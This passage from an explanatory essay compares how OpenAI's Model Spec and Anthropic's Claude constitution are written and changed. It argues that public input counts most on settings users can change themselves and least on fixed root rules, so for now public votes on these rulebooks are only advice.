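Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with problems staff notice, new products and revised safety policies.

The Spec also has levels of authority. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users can override guidelines on matters such as style, but neither users nor outside developers can override the "root" rules, which mostly forbid things like helping to cause physical harm. OpenAI says it welcomes public input at every level but is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels. The public therefore has the most influence over settings that individuals can often change for themselves, and the least over rules they can't avoid. Some of this is justified, since a survey of 1,000 people shouldn't decide whether a chatbot helps make biological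 weapons, but the argument for giving the public a say was always strongest for rules that people can't avoid.

Anthropic told participants that it would use their rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and it did so in an experimental model. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer and explains the company's reasons. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from outside experts but without a public vote.

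Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to follow the result of a public vote on its rulebook, so for now these votes are advice.
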